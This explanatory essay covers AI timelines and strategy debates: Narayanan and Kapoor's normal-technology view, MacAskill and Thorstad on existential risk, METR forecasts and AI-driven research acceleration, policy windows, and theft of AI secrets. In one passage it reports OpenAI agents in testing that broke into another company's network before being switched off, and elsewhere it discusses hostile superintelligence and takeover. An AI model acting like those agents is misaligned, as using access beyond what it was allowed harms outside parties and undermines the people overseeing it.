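Narayanan and Kapoor reject *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can have powerful AI through export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models. They think too many organisations already know how to build capable models, and that more will as costs fall. If everyone relied on a few approved models, a flaw in one could affect thousands of products at once, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Aschenbrenner wanted to guard secrets because a leak can't be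 undone. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude nearly the opposite, that a society should prepare for leaks, because one that relied on secrecy would have few other defences when secrecy failed.

Strict limits on AI could themselves be hard to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that nonproliferation would concentrate the market and give only researchers at a few companies the access needed for safety work. Regulation can also keep an industry from changing. Companies that owed their position to a licence requirement would have a strong reason to lobby to keep it, and after ten years few outsiders might have the skill to compete.

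But resilience can involve irreversible choices too. Narayanan and Kapoor favour promoting competition, partly through open releases of models, and admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. A government that changed course could stop future releases but could not recall weights people had already downloaded.

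### How the predictions have fared

The main economic prediction has held up so far. By December 2026, AI had not suddenly automated a large part of the economy. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk given to historians in November, describes people's use of generative AI as so ordinary that it is boring, though this is one observer's impression. Some companies have adopted AI quickly, but often for tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as summarizing customer support cases at Airbnb.

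Narayanan and Kapoor judged AI research less well. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They also predicted that the world in 2027 would look much like it did in 2025. Both statements looked much less plausible by November 2026, when many new mathematical results from AI had helped persuade Christiano that superintelligence might be near.

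Their position has since narrowed. In the 2025 guide, they argued that the framework would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology, but they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. *At a glance*, the pair's list of their essays, includes one from August 2026, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", which is based on two case studies. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation and named the prospects of recursive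 self-improvement among the subjects that need more evidence. They still expect human institutions to set the pace of change.

Their assumption that harm comes mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it also looks weaker, because the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's network were still in testing. However, OpenAI could switch them off, which supports the view that people can contain such failures.

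It is hard to say what would prove the framework wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it, since their claim is about how slowly society responds. They do make some more specific predictions, such as that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. But they add that better AI tools may also improve the human forecasters, so the standard AI has to beat could keep rising.

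*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. The early years of an intelligence explosion might look much like those of electricity. While adoption is slow, people have time to correct mistakes, but slow adoption is weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do the work of adapting factories and offices to use it.

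### Whether this is the hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "We live during the hinge of history", meaning that the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous and decisive. Five years before *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2020) tested a stricter version of this claim in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, asking whether people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. He measured a time's influence by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort then.

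His starting point is the number of people who may come later. If humanity settled even a small part of the galaxy, there could be a trillion trillion of them. Without further evidence, the chance that any particular person is among the million most influential would be

10⁶ / 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸

or one in a million trillion. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, it would be one in 100 million. To raise that to one in ten, the evidence would have to be about 10 million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. MacAskill notes that a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a factor of about three. The case for a decisive century, by contrast, rests on informal arguments about events that haven't happened.

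MacAskill thinks that people who conclude they live at the most important moment in history should be suspicious of their own reasoning. Any order of a shuffled pack of cards is very unlikely, but if the dealer turned over a perfect sequence, the players would suspect that nobody had shuffled the pack. The events around people are vivid, and those who want the world to take extinction seriously have a motive to exaggerate. Li Si, a philosopher in ancient China, urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

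MacAskill also argues from history. An educated European in 1600 who wanted to help humanity would have believed that witches could summon storms and accepted slavery as natural. That person would have done better to leave their money to someone living now. Knowledge and moral understanding have kept improving since, so people living now may do better to leave their money to someone in 2400. This advice fails if an AI takeover or a lock-in happens before then, because the heirs might be unable to use the money.

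MacAskill thinks the best reply to his own argument is how fast the economy is growing now. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, which can't continue for long on a historical scale. If it grew by even 2% a year for 10,000 years, there would have to be 10¹⁹ times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth can therefore last for only a small part of history, and people are more likely to invent a decisive technology while they are inventing many things quickly. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years or so around the present.

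This reply closes most of the gap. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that 10% gives each century a chance of 0.1%. Raising 0.1% to 10% takes strong evidence, enough to multiply the odds by about 110, but that is far less than 10 million. The two figures measure slightly different things, since one concerns particular people and the other a whole century. Still, they show that the dispute is mainly about what distinguishes this century from the next few dozen. MacAskill says growth alone does not distinguish it. A reliable forecast of superintelligence within years would, so much of the argument depends on how well anyone can estimate the time until superintelligence.

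Another reply is that humanity is still early in its history. Everyone lives on one planet, where a single disaster could reach them all and a message can go round the world in less than a second. The population is tiny compared with that of a civilisation spread across the stars, so one person's efforts are a larger share of the total. An early generation is also more likely to live before any lock-in or extinction, and so to have a chance of affecting it.

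MacAskill accepts that living on one planet should raise the estimate considerably. But he expects humanity to stay mostly on Earth for perhaps thousands of years, so later generations would share this advantage. A second planet would also offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence. He concludes that humanity's most influential generation has probably not been born yet, though it could arrive within a few millennia. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous, and criticises his arguments from numbers and from past progress.

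MacAskill's 2025 estimate of how much this century will settle is compatible with these doubts, because a century could settle a lot without being the most influential one.

### Why a high risk does not make this century special

Many people who want to prevent existential catastrophe argue that the risk is very high. Ord put it at one in six by 2100. The philosopher David Thorstad showed in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk doesn't by itself make prevention more valuable, and often makes it less valuable. Thorstad (2022) acknowledges in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that his model extends earlier work by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

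Suppose that each century of human existence is worth *v*, and that in every century there is the same chance *r* of extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves all later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If humanity survives, it gets this century's *v* plus the value of everything afterwards, and these add up to

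*v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*

The cut is therefore worth

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Halving the risk gains half a century on average, whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk saves humanity in 10 of every 100 possible futures, each worth an average of five centuries. Halving a 2% risk saves it in only one of every 100, but that future is worth an average of 50 centuries. A cut of a fixed size is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking one percentage point off a 20% risk gains a twentieth of a century, while taking it off a 2% risk gains half a century.

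The obvious changes to the model also fail to make reducing risk enormously valuable. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk by 10%, from 20% to 18%, is worth half as much as the present century. If centuries are instead equally valuable but the same cut applies to this and every future century, the gain is still only five-ninths of a century's value.

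Half a century of human life is a lot by ordinary standards. Cutting this century's risk by one part in a thousand would be worth about five weeks of everyone's life, and Thorstad allows that some measures may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today. He argues against the claim that prevention is astronomically more valuable than, say, fighting poverty. That claim assumes that survival now would secure an immensely long future, as do most versions of the claim that this period matters more than any later one.

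### The time of perils

High risk now can support that claim if the risk later falls sharply. Thorstad calls this the *time of perils* hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. If the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries and the risk then falls from *r* to *s* per century, the value of cutting this century's risk by *f* is

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

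The first part is what the cut gains during the dangerous period, and it can't exceed *fv*. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. Thorstad works out the total for a 10% cut when the present risk is 20%. His results, in multiples of the present century's value, include these:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
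|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Prevention is extremely valuable only if the dangerous period is short and almost no risk remains afterwards. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first person has a 64% chance of surviving to live a long life, and should do a lot to raise that chance. The second will almost certainly die within the year even if they survive today, so they might as well enjoy today rather than try to make it safer.

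Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but say little about how fast or by how much. Space settlements could protect people from an asteroid, but are much less useful against a hostile AI or a deliberately spread disease. In a 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner argued that a richer society would spend more on safety until the risk fell towards zero. But in his model risk comes from consumption, whereas the dangers that worry most pessimists come from new technology. He also assumes that societies spend their money in the best possible way.

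Cutting the risk can be worth much more even if its later fall is uncertain. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, and that otherwise it stays at 20% forever. A 10% cut is then worth 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 1.7 centuries, which is 17 times its value if the risk never falls. Those who expect a safe future therefore only need to show that it is reasonably likely. The smaller the chance they rely on, the more they depend on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous values, and MacAskill says that philosophers have no good theory of how to do that.

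### Whether AI could make the future safe

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the time of perils, because it raises too many questions for one paper. But that possibility matters most here, because superintelligence could be both the main danger and the means of ending it, which would make the dangerous period very short.

A superintelligence that shared human goals might spot an engineered virus before it spread, design a vaccine in days and stop anyone from building a hostile AI. To reach a risk of 0.1% a century, it would have to reduce the yearly chance of catastrophe to about one in 100,000 and keep it there. It would also speed up invention, which could produce new weapons. If several powers had their own superintelligences, they might still go to war. In that case the risk might fall only to 1% a century, and a 10% cut in today's risk would be worth at most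 two centuries, even if the danger ended within this century.

A single AI or government with no rivals could probably do better, because it could prevent both wars and rival projects. It would also be the dominant institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, able to keep its goals in place for as long as it wanted. The future would then be safe from extinction, but how good it would be depends on those goals.

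Lock-in can also make this century decisive, even without extinction. Suppose AI is about to lock in either a good future, worth *v* per century, or a worthless one, and the chance of the worthless one is 20%. If the result lasts 1,000 centuries, reducing that chance to 18% gains 0.02 × 1,000*v*, or 20*v*. If it lasts only ten centuries and has no effect on what follows, the same reduction gains 0.2*v*, little more than in Thorstad's simplest case. The larger gain depends on someone building a regime as durable as Finnveden and colleagues think possible, whereas extinction would last without anyone maintaining it.

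## How the time left is estimated

A reliable forecast of superintelligence within a few years would answer much of MacAskill's case against a decisive century. Forecasters can only estimate the date indirectly. Some extend the trend in the tasks AI can do, while others measure how much AI already speeds up AI research and model what would happen if that effect kept growing. In November 2026 both approaches pointed to earlier dates than most forecasters had expected that summer. But they rely on much of the same data, most of it from Anthropic and METR, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

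### The length of task an AI can finish

An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to each AI. The AI tends to fail more often as the tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the AI's success rate is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the AI may need only minutes.

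Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, the wait for a longer horizon is

months = 3.6 × log₂(target length ÷ 27 hours)

A month of full-time work, about 167 hours, is 2.6 doublings or 9.5 months away, which gives a date of September 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings or 22 months away, which gives a date of autumn 2028.

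The two figures in this calculation may come from different kinds of tasks. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers, while METR first measured many of the older models on easier ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from February 2025, a horizon of one hour. An increase from one hour to 27 in 21 months means the horizon doubled every 4.4 months. At that pace, models would reach the month-long task in nearly 12 months and the year-long task in 27 months.

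The figures fit even less well if the projection starts a year later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Doubling every 3.6 months from then would have produced about 75 hours by late November, nearly three times what METR found. The 12-hour estimate was rough because the best models failed few of METR's older tasks. Even so, results from different sets of tasks clearly don't follow a single steady trend.

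METR saw the same problem in January 2026, when it enlarged its task set from 170 to 228. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The doubling time for models since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

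In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would move the forecast by only 1.2 doublings, or about four months. The doubling time matters much more, because if horizons went back to doubling every seven months, as they did on average from 2019 to 2025, the year-long task would be 43 months away instead of 22. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also bias the doubling time.

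Task length may also be a misleading measure of AI progress. METR's method assumes that every tenfold increase in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models made the easier advance between early 2023 and early 2025, so a trend fitted through those years exaggerates how fast they were improving. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises with task length roughly as METR assumes, but Fithian had little data on very long tasks.

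A horizon of a year would not make an AI superintelligent. Many competent programmers can finish a year-long project, and an AI that fails half the time still needs someone to notice the failures. The tasks also leave out most of the skills a superintelligence would need. But a company could run thousands of copies of such an AI day and night, and if those copies could do AI research, the next advances might come much faster than the old trend suggests.

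### How fast Anthropic is moving

If AI is already speeding up AI research, the feedback loop that would drive an intelligence explosion has begun. METR looked for signs of this inside Anthropic, which gave it internal data and access to staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's work covered about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October.

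The main public evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines an AI's results on many tests into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's best models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. After considering its other evidence, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast, but said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause.

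Readers can't check most of the basis for this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is therefore METR's judgement, and although METR saw more than anyone else outside the company, it could not show its reasons.

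A less alarming explanation is that Anthropic made one big jump. Its Mythos model, announced in April 2026, scored well above the earlier trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested this could be a fluke, or that Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computing power to train it. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company can't keep making its models five times larger every few months, so improvement from increasing their size would soon slow.

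Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit this explanation, but thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and still needed a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards to fit the points. If that is right, the jump explains only part of the acceleration.

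Progress has sped up at other companies too. OpenAI tested 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on how well they predicted text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. More computing power could produce a similar improvement, so the results don't establish that AI caused the acceleration. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, but mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error.

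METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly gave each person one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the assignment was random, the difference probably came from the models and not from the people. However, AI does best at well-defined tasks like this one, and a single task is a small sample of AI research.

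### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling the pace of each researcher. She works at METR but did not take part in its Anthropic study or see the hidden evidence.

AI improves through better methods and through more computing power for training. If each normally contributes half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and about AI's share of it.

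Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which research labour *L* and computing power for experiments *C* matter equally:

progress in methods ∝ √(*L* × *C*)

With the same chips, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so they need more help to keep the pace. Cotra roughly estimates the total at ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally put the help they get from AI at about 12 times.

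Cotra compares this to a world in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to divide up the work and wait for one another. But her figure depends heavily on the equation, and employees who enjoy using a tool may overestimate how much it helps them.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company crosses it if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it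 plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### From a faster company to a date

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used METR's estimate to forecast the arrival of a *superhuman AI researcher*, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. One simple way to get 1.7 is to give AI 80% of a doubling, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

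The result of this calculation depends heavily on which value in METR's range is used. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast, AI's contribution would be 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected roughly that for 2026, and it would have surprised few people. If progress were three times as fast, AI's contribution would be about 2.4.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to get from the speed-up to a date:

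| Method | Main assumption | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run | Automation speeds things up no further | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI helps them | The estimates are accurate and keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Automation speeds things up no further | Late 2027 |
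| Extend the growth in AI's help to researchers for each point on the Epoch index | The recent rate of increase continues | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | The model is otherwise right | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date because it includes the feedback from automation and usually has a higher estimate of current AI's research taste. If the researchers also keep only runs in which the speed-up was 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moves later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November is slower than in most runs that reach 1.7 by November.

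Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the full model had put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November at less than 4%. Keeping only the runs that match this speed-up therefore means relying on a small and unusual group. If the model was wrong about the speed-up, it may also be wrong about what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

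The group has moved its estimates both later and earlier. In April 2025, its members thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI. By that December, one of the scenario's authors thought progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, all the update's authors thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They estimated that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the original scenario.

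These changes show that the group responds to evidence, but also that one new report can move its forecast by more than a year. Lifland and colleagues say METR's study was the largest single reason for the November change. If Anthropic's hidden data turned out to have a more ordinary explanation, they would have to reverse much of that change.

### How long an intelligence explosion might last

A superhuman AI researcher would still have to build a superintelligence, and forecasters disagree about how long that would take. One method Lifland and colleagues consider, a simple model by Tom Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year. It assumes a *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing many more chips. Cotra reaches a similar date by assuming the present acceleration compounds, and calls this a naive extrapolation.

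Whether progress speeds up depends on a race between two effects. Better AI does research faster, but each new discovery is harder to make than the last. Suppose AI's research ability takes six months to double the first time. If each further doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, five doublings take 17 months, and even an unlimited number would take no more than

6 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 20 months

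In reality the process would run into physical limits before then. If each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, the first five take 54 months and progress keeps slowing. Both cases start at the same pace, so measuring today's pace can't settle how long the explosion would last. Forecasters need to know how the pace is changing, which takes several good measurements spread over time, and METR has published only one study of this depth.

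A shortage of computing power could slow the process further. Suppose an experiment takes ten days of thought and ten days on the company's chips. An AI that did the thinking instantly would still need ten days instead of 20, because more intelligence wouldn't make the chips run faster. If so, research might become a few times faster and then stop accelerating until someone built more chip factories, which takes years. Chips limit progress less in Cotra's equation, where a hundred times as much labour with the same chips still makes progress ten times as fast. AI with good research taste might also get more out of the same chips by choosing fewer and smaller experiments.

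Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, but the finding is still useful evidence against an immediate slowdown. A limit that does not matter when progress is twice as fast might still matter a great deal when it is ten times as fast.

### Whether the tests resemble real work

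The tests behind most of these forecasts have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which is less often true of real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's tests with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' use of AI. For the same models, the forecast length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

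If that ratio of 33 stayed constant, real work would lag five doublings behind the tests, or 18 months at METR's pace. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the task length inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If so, the delay could be far longer.

Naam's most striking comparison is for 1 September 2026, when a forecast gives the best available model a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which would therefore be about 12 minutes and nine minutes. Part of this gap comes from the forecast, which converts scores on the Epoch index into METR horizons. METR's own tests in November found a horizon of 27 hours at a 50% success rate, and a model's horizon at 80% is always shorter. The best model may also have belonged to another company, and Naam discusses the objection that Anthropic could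 be far ahead.

He also considers the objection that some of the tasks are impossible. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length had no solution, even a perfect AI could not succeed 80% of the time. That would make the company figures too low, but it would not explain why they grew slowly.

Other tests support Naam's general point. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's own index. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Kapoor,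 who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, told reporters that he was not surprised.

Designing a test is similar to choosing a new direction for AI research, so this failure matters more than one in an unrelated skill. It suggests that AI in late 2026 could not yet replace a whole research team. But Anthropic's progress seems to have doubled despite that weakness, since people can supply the judgement while AI does most of the programming. Poor judgement is therefore a good reason to expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive later, but a weaker reason to doubt that progress is speeding up now. METR's measure of progress also misses this weakness, because it covers what Chan and Huamani call "well specified tasks".

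### How earlier forecasts did

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with the results. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected more than most, but he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

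*AI 2027* at first erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. In December 2025, the best model scored about 81% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, which was still below the level forecast for the middle of that year.

Cotra's forecast shows how hard it can be to score even a precise prediction. At the start of 2026, she expected the longest time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. When Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she concluded that she had been too cautious. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to her original forecast. But that figure came from a new, harder set of tasks. The best models might have scored much higher on the old ones, so she may still have been right that her forecast was too cautious.

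These records are a reason to distrust forecasters who confidently rule out fast progress. They are weaker evidence for any particular date for superintelligence, because they mostly cover test scores and revenue a year or two ahead. A forecaster could predict both correctly and still be wrong about whether AI can develop good judgement, or whether a chip shortage will slow progress.

### From arrival to window

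A date for superintelligence does not tell anyone how long they can wait before acting. Security, laws and treaties all take time to put in place. The time left to begin is

*W* = *A* + *E* − *L*

where *A* is the time until a superhuman AI researcher, *E* is the length of the intelligence explosion that follows, and *L* is how long the measure takes from first decision to working effect. If the point of no return comes before superintelligence, the window is shorter than this.

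The table uses three cases. In the fast case, *A* is eight months and *E* is four months. In the middle case, they are 20 months and 16 months, and in the slow case, 13 years and two years. The fast case resembles Davidson's simple model, and the 13 years in the slow case is based on Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation. The lead times are invented, and real ones vary widely.

| Measure | Lead time | Fast case | Middle case | Slow case |
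|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency rules for testing models | 9 months | 3 months left | 27 months left | 14 years left |
| A national law with a working regulator | 18 months | 6 months too late | 18 months left | 13½ years left |
| A treaty with inspections | 36 months | 24 months too late | No time left | 12 years left |

In the fast case, superintelligence is a year away, and work on a new treaty would have had to start two years ago to finish in time. In the slow case, a government could study the problem for a decade before starting on one. Whether a measure is too late, urgent or premature therefore depends on a forecast that nobody can make with confidence.

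Planning for the most likely date would be a mistake. Suppose a government gives the fast case a 25% chance, the middle case 25% and the slow case 50%. If it starts on the law today, the law has a 75% chance of being ready in time. Waiting a year would not change that, because the law would be too late in the fast case even if work began today, and in the middle case it would still be ready with six months to spare. Waiting two years would lower the chance to 50%. For a treaty, even a one-month delay would matter, lowering the chance from 75% if work began today to 50% if it began next month.

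Lead times can also change. Governments sometimes do in weeks what normally takes years, especially after a disaster, and AI could help draft laws or check whether countries are keeping to a treaty. Officials could draft an emergency law in advance, which would shorten *L* even if legislators were not yet ready to pass it. A deliberate slowdown would lengthen *A* or *E*. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

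The intelligence explosion adds no time for protection against theft, because a thief would want the superhuman AI researcher as soon as it existed. Security has to be working by then, so the time left to begin is only *A* − *L*. Christiano thought that protecting training algorithms might take six to twelve months. In the fast case, a company that needed nine months would already be a month too late. Lifland and colleagues expect that if a company trained such an AI in the near future, China could probably steal the recipe for it and perhaps the weights.

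## What has leaked since 2024

Aschenbrenner forecast that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party by June 2026. No public evidence shows that they did. Thieves have taken valuable information from AI companies, and American officials accuse Chinese companies of training their models on huge numbers of answers from American models, but neither is quite what he predicted.

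The lack of evidence doesn't refute him, because successful spies keep quiet and so do many of their victims. Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) describes an attacker who got into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023 and took information about how the company builds its AI. The *New York Times* reported the breach only in July 2024. Toner leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

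Suppose someone gave the forecast a 60% chance of coming true and thought a successful theft had a one-in-four chance of becoming public by now. Of 100 possible histories, 45 would contain a secret theft, 15 a public one, and 40 no theft. If they have heard of no theft, they can rule out the 15 and are left with 85, so the chance of a theft falls only from 60% to 45 ÷ 85, or 53%.

### Four channels

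AI can leak through four channels, which differ in what the other side gets and in what the company can do about it.

| Channel | What the other side gets | What can prevent it | What the company can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A complete, working model | Guarding the file and limiting how fast data can leave | Nothing about the stolen copy |
| Theft of methods by insiders or hackers | Knowledge of how to build a model | Limiting who knows the method | Prosecute the thief, but not erase the knowledge |
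| Distillation | Answers to use as training data | Checking customers and looking for suspicious patterns | Ban the accounts, which stops further collection |
| Voluntary release of weights | A complete, working model | Deciding not to publish | Keep later versions private |

Size also affects how easily something leaks. Toner estimates that the weights of a leading model take up several terabytes. Copying five terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 11 hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, it takes 46 days, which gives the security team time to notice. An algorithmic secret may be a single sentence, so limiting traffic won't protect it. Toner notes that researchers often carry such knowledge to another company or country when they change jobs.

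### Thefts on the public record

Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, copied large volumes of confidential files in 2022 and 2023. The Justice Department indicted him in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In January 2026 a court found him guilty, the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Much of what he took concerned Google's AI chips. According to Toner, stolen chip designs are of limited use to anyone without access to the most advanced factories, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs nearly all of those.

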